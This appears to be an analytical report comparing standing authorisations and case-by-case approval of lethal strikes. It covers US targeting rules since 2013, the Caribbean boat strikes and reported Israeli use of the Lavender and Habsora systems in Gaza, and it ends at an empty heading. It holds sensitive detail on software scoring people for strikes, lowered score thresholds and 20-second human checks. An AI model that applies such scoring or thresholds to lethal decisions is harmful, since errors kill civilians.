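# Standing authorisation and case-by-case approval of lethal strikes supported by automated identification

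## The two arrangements and what each expects of people

In military usage, targeting means choosing whom or what to attack and matching a weapon or other response to that choice. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, uses the word for any force that warring parties direct at people or objects outside their control.

A commander can authorise attacks on people in two ways. Under a standing authorisation, the commander permits attacks in advance on anyone in a designated category, so nobody has to make a new decision when a member of that category is found. Under case-by-case approval, an authorised person must decide on each target before the attack. Neither arrangement depends on computers, but targeting software lengthens the list of names, and somebody has to decide how much attention each one gets. *Modern Targeting in European Militaries*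 (2026), a paper from the London defence institute RUSI, reports that Israel "banks" targets ahead of a conflict in AI-enabled databases that track thousands of them. American forces manage and partly automate their targeting work on Palantir's Maven Smart System.

### The steps before and after a strike

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) divides the American targeting process into six phases under a joint force commander, the officer who runs an operation across land, sea and air forces. NATO also uses six phases. The US Army has its own four-phase cycle (decide, detect, deliver, assess), which a former targeting officer describes for the Modern War Institute at West Point. The phases overlap and repeat, but the process of targeting one person runs roughly as follows.

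Analysts or subordinate commanders first nominate a person as a target, and staff open an electronic folder for the intelligence, planning and legal material. Aftergood (2016), in *Joint Chiefs Urge “Due Diligence” in Targeting the Enemy*, summarised a Pentagon manual that lists individuals among five types of target and gives a terrorist group's chief accountant as an example. Under the manual, staff must tie the person's function to the commander's objectives and satisfy the law of war before he becomes a valid target. Automated identification, the use of software to flag or score people as likely members of a category, usually enters the process at nomination.

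The next step is verification, which checks that the law allows an attack on this target. American practice divides it into vetting and validation. Intelligence agencies may vet the nomination to test whether analysts have described the target's function correctly. Vetting is optional because the Joint Chiefs think that vetting every target would overload the agencies, so the commander asks for it where the risk of a mistake is high. The commander keeps the power to strike even if the agencies express doubt. A board then validates the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war and the rules of engagement.

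Trained and certified staff estimate the civilian harm that a given weapon would cause. Their estimate is used in the proportionality assessment, the legal judgement of whether the expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. The Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to be based on this number alone. If the concern about civilian harm exceeds the limits for the theatre, the decision goes up to the defence secretary or the president.

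The joint force commander approves, rejects or amends the list of targets, with advice from a military lawyer, and subordinate commanders assign forces to it. Before attacking, the unit carrying out the strike must make a final check of the target's identification and location and of whether the strike still serves the plan. It may have to cancel. Afterwards, subordinate commanders report, and staff assess what the strike achieved and whether to attack again. This assessment does not address whether the person killed was a fighter.

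The full sequence suits a target staff know about in advance. When a target appears unexpectedly, they compress the same steps, usually into the current 24-hour period. The Joint Chiefs ask for the same general standard of diligence but accept that staff may know less about such a target. Much of the speed comes from decisions the commander has already made about priorities, identification criteria, permitted actions and who may validate a target on the commander's behalf. The ordinary American process therefore includes some advance permission, though far less than a blanket order would give.

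In *Lifting the Fog of Targeting*, Ekelhof (2018) draws on interviews and conversations with more than fifty practitioners to argue that people exercise control throughout the targeting process, long before anyone fires. In NATO operations, the alliance's governing council issues approved sets of targets before the targeting cycle begins. Ekelhof estimates that intelligence personnel do roughly 85 to 90 percent of targeting work. If that is even roughly right, an officer who approves a strike at the end is mostly approving other people's work.

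### What a commander can settle beforehand

Standing authorisation and case-by-case approval are two ends of a range, and pure versions of either would be hard to find. A soldier under the broadest standing authorisation still chooses whom to fire at, and an officer who approves every strike still works within guidance written earlier. Where an arrangement falls on the range depends on five matters, each of which a commander can decide in advance or leave open.

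| Matter | Fixed in advance | Left to each case |
|---|---|---|
| Who counts as a target | Any member of a named armed group | This person, on the evidence about his role |
| How certain the identification must be | A minimum score or a list of indicators | The approver's view of whether the evidence is enough |
| How much civilian harm is acceptable | A civilian-casualty threshold: the number of expected civilian deaths up to which an officer of a given rank may approve a strike | A proportionality assessment for this strike |
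| Where and when the permission holds | A stated area, until a date or until further orders | This place, now |
| Who approves | Any officer of a stated rank or unit | A particular authority who sees the file |

An arrangement can be strict on one row and loose on another. A commander might pick each target personally but leave the time of attack open, as American planners do with on-call targets. Another commander might permit attacks on a whole armed group but still require a senior officer to judge the civilian harm every time. A legislator or investigator therefore learns rather little from an arrangement's label and does better to ask about each row.

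The last row is easy to misread, because a junior officer looking at every target under a standing authorisation can look like case-by-case approval. The officer is making a new decision about each strike only if he or she may refuse one that meets all the conditions, for instance because the evidence about the person targeted looks weak. An officer who can only confirm that the conditions hold is applying a decision the commander made earlier.

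### Rules of engagement and status

Commanders write most of these settings into rules of engagement, the orders that tell forces when, where and against whom they may use force. These rules often permit less than the law does. According to the *Operational Law Handbook* (2020), a reference work for American military lawyers, a government may put certain targets or weapons off limits for political reasons, such as influencing world opinion or keeping a conflict from escalating. An officer who shows that a strike complied with the rules has not shown that it was lawful, because the rules cannot make an unlawful attack lawful.

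The most familiar standing authorisation is a declaration that an enemy force is hostile. Soldiers may then attack people because they belong to that force, whatever they are doing at the time, which is known as status-based targeting. The Department of Defense's *DoD Law of War Manual* (2015) reproduces a card for troops of the 101st Airborne Division in Iraq in 2003. In one of its examples, an unarmed enemy soldier sees the American and only stares. The instruction is to shoot, because the man belongs to a hostile force and is a lawful target. Under rules based on conduct, a soldier would have to wait for a hostile act or a sign of hostile intent.

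The example works because everyone agrees that the man is an enemy soldier. The person taking aim can normally tell this from a uniform. When members of an armed group wear no uniform, software can be used to infer their membership instead. Drawing mainly on journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts, *Stop Saying "AI"* (Wood, Robbins and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Israeli database Lavender combines phone and messaging records, social media links and frequent changes of address into a score for each person. A signature strike involves a similar inference, since the attacker does not know who the person is and acts on behaviour that matches a pattern linked to fighters. In both cases the permission still depends on membership, as it did on the 2003 card, but membership is now a matter of probability.

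### Software that advises and weapons that select

Lavender is a decision-support system, meaning software that informs or recommends a decision which a person formally makes. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. Blanchard and Bruun (2025), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*, distinguish the two by what happens after an error. An autonomous weapon that classes a civilian as a fighter attacks unless something prevents it, whereas the same mistake by a decision-support system leads to harm only when a person accepts the output and acts on it.

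*Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) points out that the common definition of autonomous weapons includes the close-in systems that most navies have used for decades against incoming missiles. Some equipment can be used with or without an operator approving each strike. Operators of the American Patriot air-defence system can engage each target themselves or switch to a mode in which the system does it. Anduril's Altius drone can carry out a whole mission alone, but Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) cites the company's chief executive as saying in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision. Blanchard and Bruun worry that hurried operators may approve every recommendation, so that a decision-support system gradually becomes an autonomous weapon in practice.

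This distinction concerns what the machine does, whereas the choice between standing authorisation and case-by-case approval concerns what people have decided and when. A decision-support system can be used under either arrangement. An autonomous weapon always operates under a standing authorisation, however narrow, because whoever activates it has already decided in general terms what it may attack, such as "missiles approaching this ship".

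The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09 requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* cites a 2018 government paper that calls "appropriate" a flexible term. The directive covers only weapons, so it does not apply to software that only scores people. President Trump ordered an update to the directive in June 2026. A week later, US senator Gallego (2026) wrote to the defence secretary to ask what would protect commanders' and operators' judgement if the revision curtailed it.

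### One man under both arrangements

In a hypothetical case, a 30-year-old man repairs phones in a town that an armed group controls. Software scores him 83 out of 100 for membership and flags him as a junior fighter because he often calls known members, shares a chat group with others and has moved house twice in a year.

Suppose first that the commander issued a standing authorisation three months ago, with junior fighters in general in mind. It lets any duty officer order a strike on anyone in the district with a score of 80 or more, if no more than two civilian deaths are expected. This evening's duty officer sees a score of 83 for a man at an address in the district and an estimate of one civilian death, so she orders the attack. She has followed the authorisation, but nobody has asked whether the man's trade explains the calls, and the commander never considered him individually.

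That way of deciding is sound only if the judgement about the category holds for its members. It can fail even when the commander was right that fighters of this group are lawful targets. The phone repairer may not be a fighter, or he may be a fighter whose death brings so little advantage that the allowance of two civilian lives, which the commander set with an average fighter in mind, is far too high.

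Circumstances also have to stay as the commander foresaw them. In three months, displaced families may have filled the street, or the man may have sold the phone that the software tracks. Blanchard and Bruun raise the same worry about autonomous weapons. They write that a user's assessment before activation can go out of date if the surroundings change or the weapon operates for long. Circumstances can also change within minutes. In a hypothetical example from Just Security, a brigade sends drones against a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. The tanks have scattered by the time the drones arrive, and it is unclear whether the original permission covers hunting them one by one.

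If the commander requires case-by-case approval, the same flag goes to an officer who must decide about this man. The officer could find out what the man does for a living, notice that the calls fall in shop hours, ask for more surveillance or wait until he is away from his family. This takes time, information beyond the score, and enough independence to reject the software's output and disagree with colleagues who want the strike. An officer who has forty files to clear before midnight, a screen that shows a score and a map, and a superior who resents refusals will probably approve whatever the duty officer would have approved. Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, makes approval more likely still. Wood and colleagues also see a moral risk that people will use such systems to offload the decision about who might live or die.

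A standing authorisation can be made carefully, since the commander who drafts it may have weeks, several lawyers and a full intelligence staff, which the officer on the night shift does not have. Ekelhof thinks software could increase human control where it helps people understand the situation better. Jesse Crifasi, a former targeting officer who wrote for the Modern War Institute and now advises the defence industry, wants doctrine to fix the points at which a human must intervene. Under such a rule, a person would always decide at those points but might have nothing to add.

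If the man is a fighter, both arrangements may well end in the same strike, though case-by-case approval takes longer. If he only repairs phones, case-by-case approval gives a reviewer a chance to find that out. That chance depends on how often the software is wrong about people like him and how often an officer reading his file would notice the error.

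## Who may approve a strike: American rules since 2013

Before a government can review strikes case by case, it has to decide who must approve them. The United States is the best-documented case. Since 2013, three presidents have moved that power up or down the chain of command, and the government has released three of their texts, with many passages blacked out. The rules cover "direct action", the government's term for lethal strikes and capture raids against suspected terrorists, mainly outside recognised war zones. They are policy that presidents add to the laws of war, and a president can set that policy aside.

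### From named people to approved groups

The White House's *Procedures for Approving Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2013) set out President Obama's rules. An agency that wanted to kill a known person wrote a profile of him, including any gaps and contradictions in the intelligence, and its lawyers had to find that he was a lawful target. The National Counterterrorism Center made its own assessment. The deputy heads of eight departments and agencies then discussed the case. The head of the nominating agency could approve the killing only if the heads of the relevant departments all agreed and the President knew of it. The agency head could not delegate this power. If the department heads disagreed, or if the target was an American, the President decided.

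The target had to pose a "continuing, imminent threat" to Americans. The agency needed near certainty that he was at the strike location and that no non-combatant would be hurt, and it had to judge that capture was not feasible. Officials reviewed the approved names every year. The agencies had to agree on how to assess near certainty. The Intercept's *White House Finally Releases Its Playbook for Killing and Capturing Terror Suspects* (2016) pointed out that the released text gave no new insight into what intelligence a decision to kill required.

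Under the same rules, the President could also approve an operational plan that described types of target, such as vehicle bombs and explosives stores, rather than named individuals, and that included the agency's own process for approving each target. The deputies did not have to review those targets individually, so even the 2013 system contained a form of standing authorisation. The definition of a non-combatant also weakened the protection for bystanders, because it excluded anyone who was targetable as part of the enemy force. If an analyst classed the men around a target as members of that force, the agency no longer had to be nearly certain of sparing them.

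President Trump replaced these rules with the White House's *Principles, Standards, and Procedures for Direct Action Against Terrorist Targets* (2017), which made the main decision about groups rather than individuals. The President had to approve action against any group that no earlier plan covered. An agency could then propose a plan for a whole campaign against the group, and the plan set the level at which officers could approve strikes. It did not need to distinguish known individuals from other targets. The threat test now applied to the group. For a member, it was enough that removing him, alone or "as part of a broader campaign", was reasonably necessary to deal with the group's threat, which would be true of nearly all members of an armed group.

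Trump's rules kept the 2013 requirement of near certainty that civilians would not be harmed, although Gulf News' *Trump's secret rules for drone strikes outside war zones disclosed* describes the rules as flexible about exceptions. The government blacked out much of the passage on the target. The rules reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to reasonable certainty, according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*.

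President Biden took back the power to approve strikes in October 2022. Under the White House's *Presidential Policy Memorandum Governing Direct Action Counterterrorism Operations*, he personally approved each named target. The agency needed near certainty that the target belonged to a group in an approved country plan and that no non-combatant would be hurt. A strike on anyone else required a variance, an exception granted by the President. He could include variances in a country plan in advance, so strikes on categories of people remained possible. The memorandum applied everywhere except Iraq and Syria (Kokotakis, 2023, *Biden Administration Declassifies Two Counterterrorism Memorandums*).

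Under the 2022 rules, the President approved named targets case by case, but each approval was a standing authorisation as to the time and place of the strike. It normally lasted until the next annual review, and until then any authorised agency could attack the person if the conditions held.

The White House's *Report on the Legal and Policy Frameworks* (2026) records that Trump rescinded the Biden memorandum on 30 January 2025 and restored his 2017 rules. In February his defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, signed a directive that gave commanders more latitude over whom to strike. CBS News' *Trump eases rules on military raids and airstrikes* first reported the directive, and Hegseth confirmed it on social media. Commanders no longer needed what Air & Space Forces Magazine (2025) called "case-by-case approval from Washington". An official told Air Force Times that senior officers could now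 strike without White House approval if the target already had an official terrorist designation.

| Rules | Who approved a named person | Unnamed members of a group | Certainty demanded | What could be delegated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | The agency head if all relevant department heads agreed and the President knew; otherwise the President | Possible under a plan the President had approved | Near certainty about the target and about civilian safety | Approval of unnamed targets, to the agency's own process |
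| 2017 | Whoever the approved plan named | Allowed; plans need not treat them separately | Near certainty about civilian safety; reportedly reasonable certainty about the target | Approval of strikes within a plan |
| 2022 | The President | Only by a presidential variance, sometimes in advance | Near certainty about membership and civilian safety | The timing of a strike on an approved person |
| 2025 | Reportedly senior officers, for designated targets | As in 2017 | As in 2017, unless the unpublished directive changed it | More than under Biden; the exact levels are not public |

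### A name or a pattern of behaviour

When the target is a named person, officials have debated his case before anyone goes looking for him, and the attacker mainly has to establish that the person in view is the person on the list. In a signature strike there is no earlier file, so the attacker has to establish from behaviour seen from the air or picked up from a phone both that the person is a fighter and that the law allows an attack on him. "Near certainty that a lawful target is present" therefore requires a different kind of knowledge in each case.

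An attack can be lawful even if the attacker does not know the target's name, as is usual in battle. In *One Hell of a Killing Machine* (2013), the international law scholar Kevin Jon Heller assessed whether the signatures that American forces had reportedly used were adequate grounds for a strike under the laws of war. He accepted planning attacks, transporting weapons and handling explosives, because people who do these things are taking part in hostilities. He considered it inadequate that someone was a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, or that he consorted with known militants. Other signatures could be lawful, he argued, but only with evidence about the target that the United States was unlikely to have before a strike. He also argued that human rights law, where it governs, would prohibit most of the strikes that the laws of war allow.

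On Heller's account, most of the evidence behind the phone repairer's score of 83 is consorting with known members, and a stricter threshold would not fix that weakness. A repairer with more customers could score 95 on the same kind of evidence. A lawyer reviewing an automated identification system needs to know which behaviour produces the score as well as how high it is.

### How long a presidential decision took

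A classified Pentagon study from 2013, which The Intercept obtained and published with other leaked documents in 2015, describes how strikes were approved in Yemen and Somalia in 2011 and 2012, before Obama's written rules. According to CBS News's summary, all seven decision-makers, including the President, had to agree, and two independent forms of intelligence had to confirm that the target belonged to an approved organisation, with no contradictory intelligence. According to one of the leaked slides, the President took 58 days on average to sign off on a target. Forces then had 60 days to carry out the strike.

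The 58 days measure how long officials took to approve a person, not how quickly they could have acted if he had suddenly appeared. The 60-day limit matters at least as much in judging such a system, because it forced the military to return with current intelligence or drop him as a target. Under the 2022 memorandum, an approval could last about a year.

### The case for Washington and the case for the commander

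Central approval restrains the use of force partly because it is laborious. When eight agencies read the same profile, one of them is more likely to hold a report that contradicts it, and the people who want the strike cannot simply overrule the others. Central approval also makes political responsibility clear, because a president who has personally approved a name cannot easily blame a major for it. Jason Dempsey, a former Army officer quoted in Lamothe's *Pentagon relaxes rules on airstrikes, raids, officials say*, adds a strategic reason. He argues that killing people has never been hard for the American military, but that even precise strikes can create hostility towards the United States, and that commanders in the field may think too little about this.

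The usual argument for delegation is speed. Air Force Times' *Trump administration eases restrictions on military airstrikes* (2025) reports that military leaders blamed the Biden White House's involvement for slow responses to targets who soon disappear. Wes Bryant, an Air Force special operations veteran who worked on civilian protection at the Pentagon, told Lamothe that strikes had been "caught at chokepoints", which he said made sense for operations with large geopolitical consequences but not for every strike. Bradley Bowman, another former officer, welcomed faster decisions in the same interview but warned that errors on the battlefield can have strategic consequences. Another argument for delegation is that a commander's staff may have watched a district for months and may know it better than a deputy secretary in Washington who has read a few pages about it.

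The argument from speed is stronger for new or unidentified people than for those already on a list, because once Washington had approved a name, the operating agency could choose when to strike. Even for new or unidentified people, the 2013 and 2022 rules let an agency take an urgent case straight to the President, so the dispute is over whether that route was fast enough and how many cases it could handle.

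The number of names is the harder problem for central approval. Eight deputies can debate a few dozen names a year, but not the thousands that targeting software can produce. A government that adopts such software must leave most of the names waiting, let lower-ranking officers decide, or approve categories of targets instead of individual names. The 2017 rules already allowed the last two options.

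### The boat strikes: permission by category

On 2 September 2025 American forces destroyed a boat between Venezuela and Trinidad and killed all 11 people aboard. By 4 October 2026 the campaign that followed had killed at least 235 people in 70 strikes, according to ABC News' *US military says latest strike on alleged drug-smuggling boat in Caribbean* (2026). Secretary of State Marco Rubio defended the policy by arguing that seizing drugs does not deter cartels, which expect to lose two percent of their cargo.

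Permission to use force came before the choice of specific targets. In *Killing Spree*, a highly critical study from the Washington Office on Latin America (WOLA), Isacson and Walsh (2026) trace that permission to a classified directive of 25 July 2025, in which Trump authorised force against a secret list of 24 "designated terrorist organizations". In August, Hegseth ordered forces to sink suspected drug boats, destroy their cargo and kill their crews, according to officials who described the order to The Intercept (2025). Pentagon briefers said the forces did not have to positively identify everyone they killed.

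According to the Washington Post, a strike on a boat requires "reasonable certainty" that the adult males aboard are members or affiliates of a listed group. "Affiliate" is a loose term. An official conceded that targeters considered only one of the 11 people killed in the first strike to be a member and classed the other ten as affiliates. Representative Sara Jacobs said briefers told her that an affiliate could be "as much as three hops away" from the group. Senator Tim Kaine revealed in June 2026 that evidence of drugs aboard was not one of the three targeting criteria, though he could not disclose what they were.

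Each strike is attributed to a senior official. U.S. Southern Command's *Lethal Kinetic Strikes, Dec. 18, 2025* (2025), for instance, announced attacks on two vessels "at the direction of" Hegseth. In the announcements that Isacson and Walsh counted up to mid-July 2026, the regional commander had directed 30 strikes, Trump 19 and Hegseth 14. This may be case-by-case approval for each boat, but it is hard to see how it could be for each person aboard, because an approver who does not know who the people are cannot weigh the evidence about each of them.

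The reported grounds for these strikes are a vessel's route and activity, intercepted communications and the supposed affiliation of the crew. Automated identification is not among them, but the criteria are secret, so outsiders cannot rule out its use. The best available comparison for accuracy comes from the Coast Guard, which stops and searches suspected boats. Over 13 months in 2024 and 2025, it found no contraband on about one in five. This is not an error rate for the strikes, because the military may choose its targets differently, and a strike usually destroys the evidence needed to calculate one.

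The White House told Congress that Trump relies on his constitutional powers as commander in chief and on the country's right of self-defence. The administration also maintains that the United States is in a non-international armed conflict (a war between a state and organised armed groups) with the listed organisations. If so, the military could attack the crews because of their status as enemy forces. A Justice Department opinion sets out the argument. In September 2026 WOLA (2026) complained that the administration was still withholding this opinion, the list of groups and the targeting guidelines.

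*The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People* (Turse, 2025) reports that experts in the laws of war and members of Congress from both parties call the strikes illegal extrajudicial killings. They regard the crews as civilians, whom the military may not deliberately target, even if they are smugglers, unless they pose an imminent threat of violence. Isacson and Walsh add that there is no sustained fighting between the cartels and American forces, and that some of the groups lack the command structure of an armed force. They also find the government's position contradictory, because the administration asserts an armed conflict to justify the killing but tells Congress that the strikes are not "hostilities" and so need no authorisation. American forces rescued three survivors and released them, and nobody has charged them with a crime.

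The objection is strong, and better intelligence would not resolve it. Status-based targeting requires an armed conflict and an enemy force. If there is neither, even complete certainty that a man works for a cartel does not make him a lawful target. Brian Finucane, a former State Department lawyer, described the campaign to NOTUS as "a killing spree on autopilot". The phrase is polemical, but a standing authorisation does continue until someone with authority ends it.

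### What happened to civilian deaths

There is little evidence on whether each change of rules increased or reduced civilian deaths. The US director of national intelligence counted between 64 and 116 non-combatant deaths in 473 strikes outside areas of active hostilities from 2009 to 2015, and one death in 53 strikes in 2016. This decline is consistent with the 2013 rules having helped, but the first period includes more than four years before Obama issued them, the mix of countries changed, and independent monitors counted several times as many civilian deaths.

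When the 2017 rules appeared, Human Rights Watch (2017) predicted more civilian deaths, less oversight and more secrecy. Earlier that year the Trump administration had exempted three parts of Yemen from the 2013 limits, and Just Security's *Targeting Yemen and the Repeal of Obama Constraints* links the exemption to a dramatic rise in American airstrikes there. More strikes can kill more civilians even if each one is chosen as carefully as before, so a rise in deaths would not by itself show that lower approval levels led to worse decisions. In 2019 Trump ended the requirement for the intelligence director's public count.

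The 2022 memorandum changed who approved a strike and narrowed whom the military sought. A defence official told CBS News that strikes under Biden typically focused on senior leaders. This makes it hard to attribute any fall in deaths to the approval process. The same official predicted that the 2025 changes would weaken terrorist groups faster but raise the risk of flawed decisions and civilian casualties. The boat strikes are harder to assess because the government calls everyone it has killed a narco-terrorist, while its critics count the same people as civilians.

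## Gaza since October 2023: reported blanket approvals and the army's denial

The US government has released documents that set out many of the American rules. For Israel's war in Gaza, outsiders depend mainly on soldiers who spoke anonymously to journalists and on the army's replies. The soldiers and the army disagree about whether officers still judged each target or only applied a permission the army had given in advance.

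The war began after gunmen led by Hamas, the armed movement that ruled Gaza, killed about 1,200 people in southern Israel on 7 October 2023 and took more than 250 hostages. By February 2026 Gaza's Health Ministry had recorded more than 72,000 deaths, according to *Israel's leaders vowed to wipe out Gaza. AI made it possible* (Ben Daniel, 2026), a fierce critique in the magazine +972. Israeli military officials reportedly accepted a total of around 70,000.

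The army ran short of targets almost at once. Ben Daniel retells an exchange, published in the newspaper Yedioth Ahronoth, in which the chief of staff told the cabinet about 48 hours into the war that the air force had struck 1,500 targets. Prime Minister Netanyahu asked why it had not struck 5,000, and the general answered that the army did not have that many approved targets. The army said it had attacked 15,000 targets by 10 November, or more than 400 a day. The total was over twice that of the whole 51-day war of 2014.

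### Up to 20 civilians per strike

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that, immediately after the Hamas attack, the army gave mid-ranking officers the authority to strike a wide range of military targets even if up to 20 civilians might die. Officers who could previously attack a rank-and-file fighter only when he was alone outside could now attack him at home, among relatives and neighbours. The newspaper interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, including more than 25 who had helped to select or vet targets. Reuters summarised the findings in *Israeli military loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza assault*, published by GMA Network.

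The army also removed its daily limit on the total number of civilians its strikes could endanger. This may have mattered more than the limit of 20 per strike, because if fifty officers each approve one strike within that limit on the same day, the army accepts up to 1,000 civilian deaths. Under a daily limit, someone has to decide which strikes are worth making.

On a few occasions the high command approved strikes that it knew would endanger as many as 100 civilians. From November 2023 the army tightened the rules and halved the number of civilians officers could put at risk in attacks on low-level targets, but the rules remained far looser than before the war. The army acknowledged to the Times that its rules of engagement had changed after 7 October, but maintained that its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods.

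Eight months earlier, *‘Lavender’* (Abraham, 2024) had reported similar figures in +972 and its Hebrew partner Local Call, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war. One officer said that up to 20 civilians could be killed in a strike on a junior fighter, and another said 15. A senior officer, identified as B., said that the limit dropped from 15 to five after the first week and later rose again. He complained that a limit of five made attacks really difficult, because officers could not bomb a house when the whole family was home. The limit therefore prevented some strikes, at least when it was low.

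A threshold only works if the officer knows roughly how many people are in the building. The Times found that the army often relied on a statistical model, which the newspaper called crude, based mainly on estimates of mobile phone use rather than on extended surveillance of the building. In Gaza, phones were a poor guide to who was at home. Human Rights Watch (2024), which examined an Israeli system that used phone-mast data to monitor evacuations, noted that Israel had cut the power lines and that the war had wrecked much of the telephone network. Such an estimate misses people who cannot charge their phones, so a commander may conclude that a full building is nearly empty. B. said that in the first week officers did not really count the people in a house, because they could not tell whether anyone was there.

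The Times illustrated the effect of the new rules with figures from Airwars, a conflict monitor in London. Airwars' *Israel Loosened Its Rules to Bomb Hamas Fighters, Killing Many More Civilians* repeats the main figure, that 136 strikes in October 2023 alone each killed at least 15 people. That fits a limit of 15 or 20, but a death count cannot show how many deaths the officers had expected or whom they were trying to kill.

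### A score for almost everyone in Gaza

In Israel's earlier wars, Abraham's sources said, the army bombed only senior commanders in their homes, because such a strike often kills the family as well. Intelligence staff first had to "incriminate" each man by cross-checking the evidence of his rank, finding his address and contact details, and working out when he was at home. They could do this by hand for a few dozen names. Arab News' *Israeli AI used to identify 37,000 targets in Gaza* reports that officers told the Guardian that several people used to discuss each target and that a legal adviser signed it off.

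After 7 October the army decided to treat every operative of Hamas's military wing as a target of this kind, whatever his rank. This was status-based targeting, and even A., an officer who criticised the campaign to Abraham, thought it clearly lawful to kill any Hamas soldier. But Israel had not routinely tracked junior members before the war, so the army did not know who they were.

According to Abraham's sources, software called Lavender filled the gap. Its developers gave it data on known members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, a smaller group. Lavender learned which characteristics these members shared, then searched for them in the surveillance data Israel collects on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It rated almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and anyone with a high enough rating became a potential target.

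Accounts of Lavender often list features such as frequent changes of phone or address. In Abraham's report, these features come from a 2021 book about targeting machines in general. The commander of Unit 8200, an elite intelligence unit, wrote the book under a pen name and did not mention Lavender. Abraham also obtained footage of a 2023 lecture, which is firmer evidence for the scoring. In it, the head of the unit's data science and AI centre described a machine that finds "dangerous people" by their likeness to known militants. He said his team ranked the results and set the threshold for attack. He also insisted that humans made the final decisions.

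The category "Hamas fighter" was applied loosely. A source who had worked with the team that trained Lavender told Abraham that the training data included employees of the Hamas-run Internal Security Ministry, among them civil defence workers. Software trained on their communications is more likely to flag other civilians with similar habits. B. said that on days without enough targets, officers lowered the score at which people could be attacked, and at some thresholds the machine began to flag police officers and civil defence staff. Four of the six sources gave a figure of 37,000 names, but B. said this was a peak and that the number rose and fell as officers moved the threshold. The army denied to Abraham that such a kill list existed.

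The Guardian published the same officers' claims in April 2024, in *'The Machine Did It Coldly'* (McKernan and Davies, 2024). The headline comes from a remark that also appears in Abraham's report, so the two articles should count as one body of testimony. The Times's much larger set of interviews is better evidence that the limits on civilian deaths changed, although some of the same officers may be among those interviewed.

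Lavender deals with people, while another system, Habsora (Hebrew for "the gospel"), suggests buildings and other physical objects for attack. The Conversation reported that one former intelligence officer called Habsora "a mass assassination factory". In December 2023 the army said that it was using AI to select many of its targets in real time and that Habsora helped to reduce civilian casualties, according to OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023).

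### The sample and the 20-second check

At first, officers used Lavender only as an aid. About two weeks into the war, Abraham's sources said, intelligence staff manually checked a random sample of several hundred people Lavender had selected and found that it was right about their affiliation with Hamas 90 percent of the time. The reliability of that figure depends on how they drew the sample and what they counted as right. The army then gave sweeping approval for officers to adopt Lavender's lists and in effect asked them to treat each identification as an order. They did not have to find out why the software had flagged someone or look at the raw intelligence.

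Officers had one remaining check, which was to make sure that the target was a man, and listening to a voice was enough. The military wings of Hamas and Islamic Jihad have no women in their ranks, so a female target probably meant that the machine had made a mistake. B. said that he spent about 20 seconds on each target and checked dozens a day, and that he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". If the target was male, B. had permission to bomb him, subject to an examination of the expected civilian harm.

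The 20 seconds are one officer's estimate for one step, not for the whole process. Sixty such checks take only 20 minutes, so a shortage of time that day cannot fully explain why the review was so short. B. had been told to look for only one thing, which he found quickly.

That check would catch a woman using her husband's phone, but not a son, an older brother or a stranger to whom a Hamas member had given his phone. B. said that most of Lavender's mistakes were of this kind. The check would also have missed the phone repairer with a score of 83. The sources said that Lavender also wrongly flagged relatives of militants, and residents who had the same name and nickname as an operative.

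Some of the officers defended the arrangement. One argued that in war there is no time to incriminate every junior militant, and that the army should reserve its analysts for senior commanders and accept the errors. B. said that he trusted a statistical method far more than a soldier whose friend had died two days earlier. He added that everyone around him, himself included, had lost people on 7 October. It is far from obvious that a grieving officer given an hour to check would have spared more civilians than the software did. But the army could have had the software propose names and still asked a calmer officer to review the evidence for each one.

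### Waiting for the target to come home

After the army identified a target, it had to find out where and when to strike. Its surveillance could link almost everyone in Gaza to a family house. According to Abraham, programs including "Where's Daddy?" followed thousands of people at once and alerted a targeting officer when one of them came home. The officer then marked the house for bombing. During the first two weeks the army tracked several thousand people, including members of Hamas's special forces unit, its anti-tank fighters and anyone who had entered Israel on 7 October. One source said that a few weeks later the army was tracking everyone Lavender had marked.

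People well down the hierarchy could decide whom to track. One source said that he had added about 1,200 people to those being tracked, on his own initiative, because the number of attacks had fallen. This made sense to him then, and in retrospect he thought it a serious decision. In the American system of 2013, the deputy heads of eight departments and agencies would have discussed each of those names.

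Three sources said that the army used only unguided bombs on junior operatives, to save the expensive ones. Such a bomb usually destroyed the whole house with everyone in it. If the likely civilian deaths ruled out one attack, officers moved straight to the next name, since there were tens of thousands more. In several cases the army bombed a house when the target was not there, because nobody had checked again. Abraham cites UN figures showing that 6,120 of the people killed in the first month, more than half the total, belonged to 1,340 families.

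### Three people must act

The army rejected this account from the start. It told Abraham that its systems were auxiliary tools and that an analyst had to examine each target independently and verify that it was legitimate. The Israel Defense Forces (IDF 2024) published a fuller statement in June 2024 and last updated it on 19 October 2026.

The statement describes a chain of three people. A trained intelligence analyst identifies the target and must examine the basis of any software suggestion. An authorised intelligence officer then approves the identification. Finally, an operational commander who did not identify the target decides whether to strike after considering legal, humanitarian and operational advice. The army requires a separate assessment of military advantage and civilian harm for each strike, and it does not permit strikes "on a category basis" without one.

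The army describes Lavender as a general-purpose database that organises and cross-references intelligence that analysts have already gathered. It says the database is not a list of people whom forces may attack, and that nobody may identify a person as a target merely because he is in it. Habsora, which the army first used in an operation in 2021, suggests objects for an analyst to look into. The army argues that both tools make analysts better informed and less prone to error.

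The statement explains what the regulations require but does not show whether staff followed them in October 2023. It does not mention scores, thresholds, the sample check or the reported approval that followed. It also gives no figures, such as how long analysts typically spend on a name from Lavender or how many of those names they reject.

### *NAZA* and the army's seven points

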